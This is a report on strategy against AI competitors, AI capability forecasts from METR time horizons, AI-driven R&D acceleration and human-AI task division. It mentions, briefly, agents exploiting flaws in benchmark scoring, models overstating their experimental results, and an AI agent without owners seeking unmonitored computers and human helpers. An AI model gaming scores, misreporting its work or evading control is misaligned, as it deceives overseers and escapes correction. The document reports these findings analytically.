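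People usually still run or fund competing AI systems, and they can run out of money or patience. A small freight broker cannot outlast AI agents that send quotes all night, but it might outlast the investors funding a competitor's price war. The broker should therefore work out who could decide to end the price war and what would persuade them. If an agent is pursuing its own aims, there may be nobody who can call it off. Delay then helps whichever side gains more resources in the meantime, which could easily be the agent.

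An AI agent could also be the weaker side. It would then need equivalents of what guerrillas need, such as computers whose owners don't check what is running on them and people willing to act on its behalf. An organisation can make both harder to find by keeping track of its machines and limiting whom its agents can pay.

### Four theories from business

In Michael Porter's theory, published in 1980, a company's profits depend on the structure of its industry: its direct competitors, possible newcomers, substitutes, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and buyers. A company does best in a position that these forces cannot easily weaken, such as having the lowest costs or offering something distinctive.

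Porter's five forces include substitutes, so an analysis based on them would have identified free chatbots as a threat to Chegg. AI is a bigger problem for the idea that trade-offs protect a company's position. A large, low-cost freight broker used to struggle to give small customers much attention, which left room for a small broker that knew its customers by name. If AI agents can answer every customer within minutes at little cost, the large broker may no longer have to choose between low costs and attentive service. The small broker would then need to give customers another reason to stay.

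Jay Barney argued in 1991 that a company's resources give it a lasting advantage only if they are valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without a good substitute. Chegg's library of answered questions was valuable, rare and hard to imitate for years, until AI chatbots became a good substitute. An AI model on general sale isn't rare, because competitors can buy it too. Barney's theory therefore implies that buying the best model usually helps a company keep up, and that it needs something else, such as private records or customers' trust, to get ahead.

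Barney thought that some resources are safe because competitors cannot work out what makes a company successful. This part of the theory may hold less well against an AI system, which might work out more from years of the company's prices and job advertisements than a competitor's staff could. Even then, a competitor that learned that a broker succeeds because customers trust it would not gain that trust.

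David Teece and his colleagues use the term "dynamic capabilities" for a company's ability to notice changes in its market, act on them and rearrange its people and assets to suit. The theory is most useful when change is slow enough for an organisation to do all this, and when its competitors are slow too. AI agents can change too fast for either assumption to hold, because a new model can alter the work of thousands of them in a day.

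The organisation around the agents still takes time to change. Scharre (2026) writes that the real obstacles to military AI in the United States are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and cultures that resist uncomfortable change. If many companies face similar obstacles, Teece's theory becomes more important. A company that can rewrite its contracts and retrain its managers by the end of the quarter has an ability its competitors can't buy, even if they all buy the new model in the same week.

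Richard Rumelt holds that a good strategy starts with a diagnosis of the main difficulty, followed by a general policy for dealing with it and actions that support one another. This theory assumes very little about opponents, so competition with AI does little to weaken it. With CheggMate, Chegg treated a free substitute as though it were another subscription service, which shows how much the diagnosis matters. Rumelt does assume that somebody in the organisation understands the business well enough to make the diagnosis. A broker whose staff can no longer price a shipment may also have lost the ability to diagnose its main difficulty.

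### Copies and suppliers

These theories treat an opponent as one army or one company. If it loses its best general, or its best engineer resigns, it has to manage without them. An AI opponent can replace a lost agent with an identical one, and it can copy a good one as many times as its compute allows. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system that learns to write a doctoral thesis in a month and then makes 1,000 copies of itself, which produce 1,000 theses in the same time.

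Copying also has drawbacks for the opponent. Every copy uses processing power and electricity, and identical copies share the same weaknesses. A misleading document that fools one purchasing agent may fool all of them, whereas one of fifty human buyers might have spotted the problem. A company that relies on many copies of one agent should therefore consider using a different model to check their work.

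An AI opponent may also depend on a supplier that can refuse to serve it. Clausewitz called war the continuation of policy by other means, which assumes that a state controls those means. De Roucy-Rochegonde questions this assumption by citing the US Secretary of War's decision in March 2026 to declare Anthropic, an AI developer, a risk to the national security supply chain. The decision followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military uses of its models. She argues that a private company had in effect exercised a veto over how a state used a military capability.

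"Veto" may be too strong, because a government can punish a supplier or look for another. But the dispute shows that a state can own an army and still need a company's permission to use part of it. Businesses are in a weaker position than the Pentagon. Porter's advice about powerful suppliers applies to them almost unchanged, except that a company's AI supplier may also supply its competitors or enter its market.

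### Whether military thinking is too human

Zweibelson, who writes on military theory, thinks adjustments like these will eventually be useless. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), he observes that people devised every existing theory of war, and suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might develop ideas about war they could not follow. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) takes its title from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to computers like slow whale sounds. People might still be targets in such a war but have no part in directing it.

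Zweibelson's 2026 article distinguishes three conflicts. First, people race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant field. Those who have it then confront those who do not. Finally, people may face the AGI itself. He accepts that conventional military thinking may help with the race. He expects people to cling to it in the second conflict, and thinks no existing philosophy of war will be relevant in the third.

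Zweibelson calls the kind of war he has in mind "phantasmal" because it attacks people's shared sense of what is real. In one of his fictional scenarios, about 80 percent of Taiwan's people lose the will to resist a Chinese takeover almost overnight. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the other 20 percent seem to rarely use computers or certain social media. Zweibelson thinks Sun Tzu, who prized deception and victory without battle, is the only one of the older writers whose ideas can accommodate this kind of war.

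Zweibelson's argument is strongest where older theory depends on human bodies and emotions. He goes too far in inferring that a theory applies only to humans because humans created it. Arithmetic is also a human invention, and it applies to machines. Luttwak's account of countermeasures requires only an opponent that learns. Even the Taiwan scenario fits Clausewitz better than Zweibelson allows, because its purpose is to break a people's will, although without the violence that Clausewitz considered essential.

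It is also hard to know what evidence would count against the idea of a war that people lose without noticing. Compagnoni objects to a similar claim, that the arrival of superintelligent AI would end the world. He argues that if nobody can know what comes afterwards, nobody can conclude that it will destroy humanity rather than save it. Zweibelson's practical advice is more ordinary than his theory. He says that AGI appears to need specialist engineers, large server farms, advanced chips and electricity "for now", and discusses export controls on chips as a way to slow competitors.

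*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the most developed reply to ideas like Zweibelson's, starts from those needs. It argues that AI has succeeded in business because business supplies plentiful data, repeated practice and enforceable laws, but that war destroys or fails to provide all three. Armies also adapt to new weapons, so although a swarm of AI drones might easily defeat today's infantry, the infantry will have changed by the time such swarms are in use.

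The article's best historical example is the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change its missiles on the day of the attack. Other military software became reliable only because programmers kept repairing it in the field, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs. AI agents can now make some software repairs within minutes, which weakens this last objection but does not solve the problem of testing.

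The article's joke that war at machine speed was "just 10 years away, and it always will be" is also out of date. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that in April 2026, Ukraine's president announced that his army had captured an enemy position using only robots and drones. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 test. Human institutions have not kept AI out of combat, but they still shape what it does there, as the old intelligence behind the Minab strike and the dispute with Anthropic show.

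The two sides are partly talking about different opponents. Zweibelson's bleakest conclusions concern an AI that no longer needs people, while the reply describes AI that depends on them for data, repairs and permission. A planner can ask whether a particular system would soon stop working if its owners, suppliers and maintenance staff all stopped cooperating. If it would, most of the older theory can still be applied to it. The table below assumes an opponent that depends on people in this way.

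| Theory | What carries over | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clausewitz on friction and will | Opponents resist, and plans go wrong | Look for friction in data, software and checking | Counting on an AI system's fear or exhaustion |
| Sun Tzu on knowing the enemy | Study the opponent and expect deception | Repeat the study after every update | Treating the opponent's character as fixed |
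| Schelling on commitment and focal points | A visible commitment can change the other side's choice | Threaten what the agent's goal or its owners depend on, and spell out terms | Assuming that AI shares human fears and ideas of the obvious |
| Luttwak on counters | Success provokes a response | Find out how the opponent's system gets its updates | Expecting a published method to stay effective for long |
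| Arreguín-Toft on weak actors | Avoid fighting on the stronger side's terms | Identify the people who could lose patience | Trying to outlast an agent with nobody behind it |
| Porter on position | Substitutes, suppliers and buyers affect profits | Treat the AI provider as a supplier that may become a competitor | Relying on the old trade-off between low cost and personal attention |
| Barney on resources | What everybody can buy gives no lasting lead | Check for AI substitutes before relying on a scarce resource | Assuming that competitors cannot work out the reasons for success |
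| Teece on dynamic capabilities | The ability to reorganise is valuable | Review plans more often | Assuming that competitors change as slowly as before |
| Rumelt on diagnosis | Identify the main difficulty before acting | Consider that there may be no opponent at all | Very little, while people can still make the diagnosis |

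## Forecasting AI capability and timing commitments

Many plans depend on when AI will be able to do a particular job. A freight broker should not sign a ten-year lease on a call centre if AI agents will be handling most of its calls in two years, but it may regret closing the call centre if they won't be ready for six years. Nobody can give the broker an exact date, but it can work out what date a trend implies and how far that date moves if an assumption is wrong.

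### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the trend that planners cite most often. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it drops to 50 percent. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, this length was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

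The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An agent can also succeed reliably on some tasks near its 50 percent horizon and fail reliably on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would have fixed only some of the failures.

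By 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates that November with a set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models could then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

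Other estimates of the doubling time differ, mostly because they start the trend in different years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, it was 165 days since 2023.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is now H and a job needs a horizon of T, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(T/H). Suppose the freight broker wants an AI agent to do software projects that take an engineer a month, or about 160 working hours. Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, or 7.2 months at the latest rate. Counting from November 2026, that gives June 2027.

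An agent that fails half the time may be of little use to the broker, so it might require 80 percent success. METR put GPT-5's horizon at that success rate at only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), about 5.5 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers from METR's data that this ratio stays roughly constant as models improve, so requiring 80 percent success means the horizon must double about two and a half more times.

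| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 160-hour tasks at 50% success | 160-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Trend since 2024 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4.3 months | Trend since 2023 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 6.5 months | Trend since 2019 | December 2027 | April 2029 |

The doubling time matters more for distant targets because the gap between forecasts grows with each doubling. Switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the 50 percent date by seven months and the 80 percent date by sixteen.

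For some jobs, even 80 percent is far too low. If the curve for GPT-5 held at very high success rates, its 99 percent horizon would have been about 30 seconds. By the same arithmetic, the broker would not get 99 percent success on month-long projects until late 2029, even at the latest rate. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. The 2029 date is therefore little more than a warning that high reliability could arrive years after the headline results.

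The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the latest doubling rate, that would move every date in the table a little over four months earlier or later.

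Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally hard for AI systems, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2023 began in that easier range, which could make it look too fast. But the horizon has kept doubling at a similar pace far beyond 30 minutes, so the easier start can't fully explain the trend's speed.

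A more common error is to extrapolate in a straight line. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. A planner who expected the same number of extra minutes each month would have forecast about 11 hours for November 2026, when the actual figure was around 40. (METR had changed the tasks again by then, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.)

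Even forecasters who expect exponential growth can be too cautious. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. Planners who use such forecasts should recalculate after every major release rather than wait for the annual budget.

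### Benchmark scores and real work

*How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that some chief executives have radically changed their strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The article points out that METR's chart doesn't show that AI could do this, since the chart covers only programming and AI research tasks.

METR also cautions that its human testers were new to each task, so a two-hour task in the test might take an experienced employee much less time. It adds that the tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, whereas real jobs involve other people and vague aims. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the scored successes illegitimate, typically because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

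*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published from its own offices. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. This puts their 50 percent horizon on real work at roughly three hours, while METR's benchmark figure is about 40 hours, some thirteen times longer. If that ratio stayed constant, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark by almost four doublings, or just over a year.

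Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at 80 percent success. Benchmarks imply horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data suggest, and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated them from a general index of benchmark scores. If employees asked for things nobody could do, those requests would also lower the success rate, however short the tasks were.

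Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict, but four months is a short period. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent. By that measure, performance on real work is improving quickly, though from a much lower level than the benchmark scores suggest.

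The gap seems largest where judgement matters. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

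The freight broker can measure the gap itself. It could give an agent 50 jobs that its staff have already finished, record how long each took a person, and have a manager who doesn't know who did the work decide which results are acceptable. The length of the longest jobs the agent does reliably enough is a better starting point for the arithmetic than METR's 40 hours.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

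All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. It might shorten if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, and the leading developers disagree about whether this has begun.

The strongest evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret much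 of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the findings mean Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

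A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of useful work and only keeping progress steady. Still, the October report deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview because it had measurements to support it.

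OpenAI's figures help explain how agents could do so much work without speeding up overall progress. Agents handled 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If the tasks that agents do badly are holding up a project, doing the other tasks faster will not finish it much sooner.

Inventing new methods may be one of the harder tasks for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. The test covered only one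 problem, and AI has made major discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Still, the results suggest that AI can help with engineering before it can direct research.

The Anthropic finding is a good reason for planners to include a scenario with a shorter doubling time, but not to halve every forecast. METR's latest trend already includes any acceleration up to November 2026, so halving it would count some progress twice. Future acceleration also matters less for near targets than for distant ones. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, five doublings would take about 15 months instead of 18, and ten would take about 23 instead of 36.

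### Why adoption lags behind capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts of this kind are of little use for predicting when AI will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and the spread of those products through society. Methods can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the work to suit the motor.

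They give several reasons for expecting AI to be similar. Organisations and laws change slowly, and much of the knowledge a job requires isn't written down, so developers can learn it only by deploying a system and seeing what goes wrong. Where mistakes are dangerous, people rightly insist on testing the system first. Their example is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

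The rapid progress of AI since 2025 does not refute this argument, which allows for rapid progress in methods. OpenAI's internal figures, Epoch AI's workplace tests and the slow pace at which many firms have turned AI into profit all support it. Its weakness is that some uses of AI don't require an organisation to change first. Chegg's students, for example, could start using ChatGPT without a new building or a regulator's approval. AI developers who use AI to build better AI also face fewer of these obstacles than hospitals do, so capability could advance quickly while the rest of the economy adapts slowly.

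How long the lag lasts depends on who has to change. If customers can switch on their own, as Chegg's could, an organisation should prepare for the date when the technology becomes good enough and cheap enough. A broker forecasting its own savings should add the time needed to rewrite contracts, connect systems and retrain staff. An organisation that used the same date for both forecasts would probably see the threat too late and expect the savings too soon.

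### When it pays to wait

If tools are improving quickly, an organisation may finish a long project sooner by starting later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) showed this for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Computers were then doubling in speed about every 18 months, so an astronomer with a big enough calculation could wait, buy a faster computer, and still finish earlier. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to a voyage to a nearby star, where a faster ship that leaves later may overtake the first one. Kennedy also showed that waiting indefinitely is a mistake, because one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

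Suppose a project would take L months with today's tools, the speed of the tools doubles every D months, and the project has to keep whatever tools it starts with. After a wait of w months, the work itself takes L·2^(−w/D) months, so the total is

w + L·2^(−w/D).

Each month of waiting costs a month and shortens the work. The best time to start is when one more month of waiting would shorten the work by exactly a month. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

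w = D·log₂(L·ln 2/D).

This is positive only if L exceeds D/ln 2, about 1.44 times the doubling time. Shorter projects should start at once. For the astronomers, the threshold was 26 months.

If tools double in speed every 12 months, a project that would take 24 months with today's tools finishes earliest if it starts after a delay of 5.7 months. It then finishes about 23 months from now. That saves only one month, although the organisation's staff are also free for other work during the delay. If tools double in speed every 6 months, the best delay is 8.8 months, and the project finishes about 17.5 months from now.

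The risk of waiting is that the forecast may be wrong. An organisation that waits because it expects a 6-month doubling time loses very little if the actual doubling time is 12 months, since it still finishes after about 23 months. But if the tools stop improving, it finishes after almost 33 months, nearly nine months later than if it had started immediately.

The calculation also changes completely if the project can adopt better tools along the way. With a 12-month doubling time, an organisation that starts now and upgrades once, after 5.7 months, will finish after about 19 months. One that spends those 5.7 months waiting needs 23. The work done early on the old tools is a pure gain, as long as nobody has to redo it. With continuous upgrades, the total for a start today is

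D·log₂(1 + L·ln 2/D),

which comes to about 15 months, and any delay makes the finish later.

Most software projects can start now, because a team can switch to a better model halfway through. Waiting makes more sense for something like a military drone whose design the manufacturer must freeze before production, or a system that a regulator must reapprove after every change. Many projects have some parts that can start now and others that should wait. A freight broker, for example, could start cleaning up its shipping records now, since any future AI system will need them, and put off a three-year contract that ties it to one model.

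D measures how quickly a whole project gets done, including the parts AI doesn't help with. An organisation should estimate it by timing similar projects of its own with successive generations of tools. METR's 3.6 months is the wrong value for D because it is based on time horizons, which measure the length of task AI can complete. Google DeepMind's experience shows how different the two measures can be.

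The formula also leaves out competitors and what people learn by doing the work. If the broker's customers sign long contracts with whoever offers instant quotes first, finishing a month earlier could be worth a great deal, but so could having a crude version running a year before that.

An organisation can also misuse the formula to put off a decision indefinitely. Under the formula's assumptions, once the best delay has passed, the remaining work takes exactly D/ln 2 months and the formula gives no further delay. If the broker repeats the calculation after six months and gets another six-month delay, either the project has grown or somebody has changed the forecast, and the broker should find out which before agreeing to wait again.

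## Dividing work between people and AI

Once an AI system can do part of a job, an organisation has to decide which parts to hand over and whether people should check the results. Keeping a person involved at every step may not help, because experiments show that two judgements are often no better than one.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two standards of success. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. Suppose the freight broker's staff predict delivery dates correctly 70 percent of the time, an AI system manages 85 percent, and staff who consult the AI reach 80 percent. The staff have improved by ten points, which is augmentation, but there is no synergy because the AI is more accurate alone. The improvement is worth having if a person has to make the prediction anyway, but if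 the broker could automate the job, it is paying staff for less accurate predictions than the AI would make without them.

### What the experiments show

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which updates their 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The 2024 version covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predated today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores). But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

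For the update, AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone, or 0.20 lower when eight unusual experiments were excluded. In the Kickstarter tournament, adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's also made the result less accurate than Gemini's ranking alone.

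People outperformed the AI in some experiments, so these results don't justify automating everything. They do suggest that organisations often combine people and AI poorly. Combinations did better on both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, but the paper reports no such benefit for synergy. This may be because explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, which helps them whenever the AI is better at the task, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

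Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes a breast-cancer screening trial that divided work between radiologists and AI. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, AI helped decide which scans needed two readings and which needed one, and it helped the radiologists spot cancers. Their reading workload fell by 44.3 percent, and they found a similar number of cancers. Heydari points out that the trial compared two ways of running a clinic and doesn't establish synergy, which would require testing the AI alone.

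The finding about divided work is only a correlation. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The pipeline accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English, so the evidence lags behind the newest models, and people checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The synergy figure is also slightly biased, because its benchmark is the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be a little too high.

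### When a reviewer should overrule the AI

A competent reviewer can make a good AI system's results worse. Suppose the broker's AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a shipment will clear customs on time and gets 90 right, while a reviewer working alone would get 80 right. If the reviewer overrides 15 of the AI's answers, fixing 4 errors but changing 11 right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 90 + 4 − 11 = 83 right.

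A manager who compared this with the reviewer's usual 80 would call it a success. The AI alone would have scored 90.

If the AI gets A answers right and the reviewer overrides n of them, with a share q of those overrides correct, the team's score is

A + qn − (1 − q)n = A + n(2q − 1).

The second term is positive only if q is above one half, so overrides improve the score only if more than half of them are right. In the example, q is 4/15, or 27 percent. The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so someone much less accurate than the AI can still improve its results by overriding it rarely and at the right moments. If this reviewer had overridden only six answers and fixed the same four errors, the team would have scored 92.

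Finding those moments gets harder as the AI improves. The table assumes a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's correct answers out of 100 | Errors the reviewer could fix | Correct answers the reviewer could spoil | How often the reviewer is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 90 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 95 | 4 | 19 | 17% |
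| 98 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 8% |

The reviewer in the example did about as well as someone who chose at random which disagreements to act on. To be useful, a reviewer needs some way to tell which ones to act on, such as information the AI lacks or experience of where it tends to fail.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove more generally that synergy depends on one party being able to identify and correct the other's errors, and that good overall scores for both don't guarantee it. They call a successful intervention "corrective overriding" and a harmful one "detrimental overriding". In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI makes people less willing to correct it. So a reviewer can fail by intervening too little as well as too much. They also found that synergy was still possible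 when people accepted some of the AI's mistakes, provided that people and AI tended to make mistakes on different cases.

The one-half rule applies only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose the AI classifies a container as safe and the reviewer suspects that it holds dangerous goods. If an unnecessary inspection costs $500 and a missed hazard costs $50,000, overriding the AI is worthwhile if the override is right more than about 1 percent of the time (500/50,500). With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so it is safer to count how many answers overrides correct and how many they make wrong than to rely on a percentage.

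### What happened to human-computer chess teams

For about twenty years, chess players have worked with machines that play better than they do. In freestyle chess, competitors may use any help, including computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported a surprise win by two amateurs using three computers, who beat teams of strong grandmasters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI and the ‘Augmentation’ Fallacy* attributes their success to a process in which either the people or the machines took the lead, depending on the position and the opponent.

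*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, later compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers alone, using a newer chess program to rate the moves. The teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they chose the move the program rated best, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. The size of mistakes is probably the better measure, since a move can be almost as good as the one rated best. But the computers that did best on this measure had more thinking time than the teams, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the teams.

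By 2013 the human advantage was fading. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) listed choosing which lines the computer should examine, looking harder at positions where two programs disagreed, stopping the computer from wasting time on obvious moves, and setting traps for an opponent's program. Some players thought none of this helped any longer in a 90-minute game, although it still did when players had a day for each move.

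Correspondence chess gives players that much time and lets them use computers. The world final that ended in 2022 produced only one ordinary win in 120 games, leaving aside a clerical error and a player who forfeited, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from one player's sudden death, and ten people shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98 percent.

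Jon Edwards, who won the earlier of those finals, makes the best case that people still had something to add. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes two wins that began with moves whose value lay too far ahead for the programs of the time to calculate. In another game, a draw in the world final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a single pawn, as part of a plan to break open the position. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. Edwards thinks such slow plans may be the main hope left for people now that programs have improved so much.

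The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because every finalist has both a strong program and a person. If each person contributes about the same amount, nobody gains an advantage. A fairer test would match players and their programs against the same programs running without human help on the same hardware. Still, there must be a limit to what people can add when the programs hardly ever make a losing mistake.

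Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 percent and Leela 35 percent against the same opponent, counting a draw as half a win. With a powerful chess engine as manager, the team scored 50 percent at most, although that engine would have scored 94 percent playing alone. A manager with no chess training, which learned from results whose move to pick in which positions, reached 54 percent. A manager that could foresee the opponent's replies reached 80 percent.

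The researchers then made Leela and the opponent stronger but left Maia unchanged. The teams run by the two realistic managers soon did no better than Leela alone, while the manager with foresight still found considerable gains. Maia still suggested good moves, but neither realistic manager could pick them out. The broker has the same problem with its customs reviewer, and expertise in the subject only partly solves it. Although the engine played brilliantly, it was a mediocre manager, perhaps because it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself.

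### Longer lists and the same forecasts

A manager who asks a language model about a strategic decision usually gets a list of considerations rather than a single move to accept or reject. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) tested whether such lists help. They showed pitch videos from two young companies to 348 people with experience of business strategy. One company sold a water-filter bottle and the other a charging device for power sockets. Participants listed the pros and cons of each company and predicted which would succeed. Some could consult a chatbot, and some had only three minutes for each company.

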